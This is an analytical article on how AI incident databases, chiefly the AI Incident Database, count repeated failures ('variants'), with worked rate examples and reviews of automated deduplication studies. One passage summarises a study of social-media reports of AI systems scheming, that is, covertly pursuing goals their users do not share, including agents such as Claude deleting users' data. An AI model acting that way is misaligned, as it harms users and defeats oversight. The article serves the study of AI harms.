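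A variant fits neither instruction. Entering the original incident's ID makes the new event look like another article about the old one, while leaving the field blank makes it look like an unconnected incident. The live form may have an option that the table leaves out, but Atherton and McGregor don't explain how to create a variant anywhere in the guide. They supply a ready-made note for explaining why an editor created a new incident rather than a variant, but no equivalent for the opposite decision.

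The incident pages suggest another way to file. Each has a "Variants" section, where the question "Seen something similar?" follows a note that variants don't need an outside report. Someone who has just received a dangerous answer from a chatbot might reasonably respond by submitting the conversation.

Under the guide, that submission could fail because it may lack a public source, and because no harm followed if the user recognised the danger and ignored the answer. Waiving the requirement for an outside source would solve only the first problem, since a variant still has to be an incident. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues planned to start by collecting harmful chatbot text. Under the 2026 guide, such text would therefore often be filed as an issue or rejected.

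## Has the variant made repeated AI failures countable?

The variant apparently hasn't made repeated AI failures countable. Anyone can download the AI Incident Database's archive, and papers about it regularly give its number of incidents and reports, but nobody seems to have published a count of its variants. A November 2025 copy of the database's page for Incident 420 lists no variants. This is weak evidence, because a saved copy can miss content that a page loads after it opens. Still, if variants had accumulated anywhere, it would probably be there, because the incident involves harmful text from ChatGPT, the kind of material that McGregor and colleagues had planned to start indexing "soon".

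Paeth and colleagues described the database's editing problems in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025. They still listed multiplicity among the main challenges, and they described the variant as something the AIID had "proposed" as "a potential way" to deal with it. They reported how many incidents had labels from each taxonomy, but gave no number of variants and no example of one. They also wrote that databases increasingly needed a lightweight way to connect similar incidents, which suggests they did not think they already had one that worked. In addition, they suggested that specialists run separate databases for particular types of incident, as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database does for faked political media.

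McGregor himself has since used another method to count repeats. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, he and six co-authors needed to know how many harms each database entry described. Some described one and others hundreds. They had a language model read the relevant entries and estimate a range for each, rather than adding up variants.

The only published figure that looks like a count of variants comes from a misuse of the term. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested software on a set of texts that "contains 475 variants". They used an October 2024 snapshot of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and held back an eighth of the reports for testing. The 475 are those reports, which are documents attached to incidents, not further events. A reader could easily take the 475 for a real count, because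 the paper correctly defines a variant as an event earlier on.

### Reports that don't give the cause

Editors may have filed few variants partly because they can rarely show that two failures had the same cause. Of the Tesla records that Paeth and colleagues cite, Incident 145, about the Moon, has the cause in its title. The title of Incident 434, about the tunnel pile-up, gives no cause and describes the car as only "allegedly" in self-driving mode, so it's also unclear whether the self-driving system was in control. If another Tesla braked in a tunnel and caused a similar crash, an editor might have no way of knowing whether the software had misread a shadow both times or a driver had braked in one of them.

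Incident 711 covers the Autopilot probe that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. To turn that record into one incident and a dozen variants, an editor would have to tell the crashes apart and then show that they shared a cause. Paeth and colleagues cite it as an example of reporting that doesn't give editors enough information to separate the events.

Laws that force companies to report could reveal facts hidden from outsiders, such as those in a carmaker's logs, but they couldn't recover data that a company never logged or that somebody destroyed or corrupted. Paeth and colleagues add that a claim about cause is partly a claim about what would have happened without the AI system, which no log records.

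The database already has a partial solution in its GMF taxonomy, which covers the causes of failures. Annotators who apply it mark each technical cause as known or potential. Editors could do the same with variants and file the second tunnel crash as a possible variant of the first. A researcher could then count variants with and without the possible ones to see how much the total depended on guesswork. The October 2026 guide has no such category, so doubtful cases usually become related incidents.

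### Products that change but keep their name

Even good evidence about two events may not establish that they involved the same system, because the system behind a brand name can change, as Atherton and McGregor warn. These changes can be large. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from January 2024 to July 2025. The figure fell to about 20% in August and September 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to about 8% for the rest of the year, after an update. These estimates rest on OpenAI's own tests and some simplifying assumptions, but the direction is clear enough.

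Two people might come to harm after getting similar answers from ChatGPT, one in July 2025 and the other in November. If an editor treats ChatGPT as one system, the November case could be a variant of the July one. Readers might then take the growing list of variants as a sign that nothing had changed, although OpenAI had replaced the model and cut the rate of bad answers by more than four-fifths. If the editor treats each model as a separate system, the November case is a new incident, and the archive gains another incident whenever an old failure persists after a model update.

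The second approach also requires the editor to know which model each person used. The editor can't determine this from the date alone, because some users could choose a model other than the default.

The same problem arises within a single long incident. Paeth and colleagues note that an episode lasting months or years may involve several versions of a model and new safeguards, and that each change can introduce new ways to fail. Recording a date and a version for every variant would solve much of this problem, because researchers could then group the events by product or model. A news report may give the date, but often only the developer will know the version.

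### Records, events and rates

Imagine that editors had solved all these problems and found every variant that anyone reported. The table shows an invented archive with three incidents.

| System in the first incident | Variants | Events | Times people used the system | Reported events per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Robotaxi | 4 | 5 | 1 million | 5 |
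| Chatbot | 40 | 41 | 100 million | 0.41 |
| Total | 44 | 47 | | |

The archive has three records but 47 events. The event count is more informative, because counting records makes the triage tool and the chatbot look equally troublesome. But neither count adjusts for how often people used each system. The chatbot has 41 times as many events as the triage tool, but people used it 10,000 times as often, so a single use of the triage tool looks far more dangerous.

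Even that conclusion depends on how completely each system's failures are reported. Suppose the hospital has to report every failure, but editors learn of only one in 1,000 harmful chatbot conversations. The true number of chatbot events would then be 41,000, or 410 per million uses, and the chatbot would be the most dangerous of the three.

McGregor and his co-authors built their 2026 framework around this problem. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up at least three things: how readily people notice and report harm, how much people use the system (its "exposure"), and how likely each use is to cause harm. Under the framework, an analyst first defines exactly which harm to count, among whom and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows more slowly than use, each use is becoming safer, even though total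 harm is rising.

They tried this on conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in an estimated 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers classified the trend as "mitigating", their term for growing use with less harm per use. But once they allowed for the uncertainty in their estimates, the probability of "mitigating" was only 59%. There was a 10% chance that harm per use was rising and a 32% chance that the trend was too flat to classify.

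The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were about individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. The language model estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them in two of the general accounts. One of those two was based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking. The total for 2025 could therefore be six, 12 or more than 100,000, depending on whether one counts entries about individuals, all entries, or the upper estimate of harms.

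The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but once the researchers had removed duplicates and general accounts, only three individual cases remained.

Variants couldn't have closed a gap this large. At one minute each, entering 4 million variants would take an editor who works 2,000 hours a year about 33 years. Most of these conversations probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because the framework counts the chatbot's bad response as the harm, while Atherton and McGregor usually want to see some consequence. For harms this common or this private, the researchers recommend surveys and data from the companies. They use incident databases mainly to set a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than what is on record. More variants would raise that minimum, which would matter most for failures rare enough that editors hear about a large share of them.

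Self-driving car failures are easier to count because California requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has figures for miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those records with 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. The AIID had no incidents in 57% of those months, and its reports came an average of 170 days after the event. California's records are enough to calculate collisions per mile without variants.

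Hardly any other AI product has records like these. For deepfakes, the same researchers had to estimate exposure from the number of "stars" on eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it shows interest in a tool but not how many fakes people made with it.

### Could software find the repeats?

Software might sort repeated failures if editors don't have time to do it by hand. Three recent projects group reports of AI failures automatically, at least in part, but they all try to establish whether two texts describe the same event. A variant has to be a separate event from the original incident, and checking the three conditions makes sense only once that is established.

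Russo and colleagues' software is meant to help editors attach new reports to existing incidents. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then ranks the incidents by how closely they match the report. The right incident was among the top three for 98.2% of the test reports. With only the headline, the figure fell to 77.2%, and it was 58.4% for an older method based on matching words.

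This would help with the first step in the editors' guide, searching for an existing record. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already on file, so the test didn't measure whether the software could recognise a new event. Given an article about a second robotaxi blocking a second ambulance, it would probably put the first obstruction at the top of its list, and a hurried editor might then file the article as another report on the first. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording can hide different causal mechanisms. They suggest that large language models might find deeper causal links, but a model can't extract a cause that the article doesn't include.

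The second project looked for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded most of them, and another scored the remaining 183,420 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. This left 895 credible reports, many of which described the same events.

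The researchers removed the duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts that described an event in similar language. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts were less than 60 days apart and similar enough in wording. Finally, they checked 14 viral cases by hand. They ended up with 698 incidents.

The second stage comes close to treating variants as duplicates. If Claude deleted the files of two unconnected users in the same month, the product and the action would match, and the posts would be grouped together if they were similar enough. The study would then count one event instead of two, even though the two were quite possibly an incident and its variant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method may merge separate incidents as well as miss duplicates, so the true figure could be higher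 or lower than 698.

They also found that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7. This makes it less likely that the rise in incidents came simply from people posting more about the subject. It doesn't show that each use of an AI agent became riskier, because the number of posts doesn't measure how much people used agents.

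*Whose Risks Count?*, from November 2026, takes the opposite approach to doubtful cases. It merges records from the AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third archive, the AIAAIC Repository, into 9,001 incidents. The researchers joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then looked for similar records dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which described the same occurrence or continuous episode. The paper's headline figure of 1,901 covers the incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings from before and after the event.

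The model had instructions to keep "separate occurrences of the same kind" apart, and to keep records apart whenever it was unsure. The researchers reasoned that a wrong match loses an incident from the data, while a missed match leaves a duplicate. The grouping step never merged two records that human editors at the AIID or AIAAIC had created. Those pairs went through a separate check, in which the model had to judge them the same in at least two of three runs for them to count as a match.

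These rules preserve repeated events better than the scheming study's do, but they don't mark them as repeats. If two Waymos each blocked an ambulance on different days, the final data would contain two incidents. Both might be labeled with the same company and type of risk, but so might two Waymo failures with unrelated causes.
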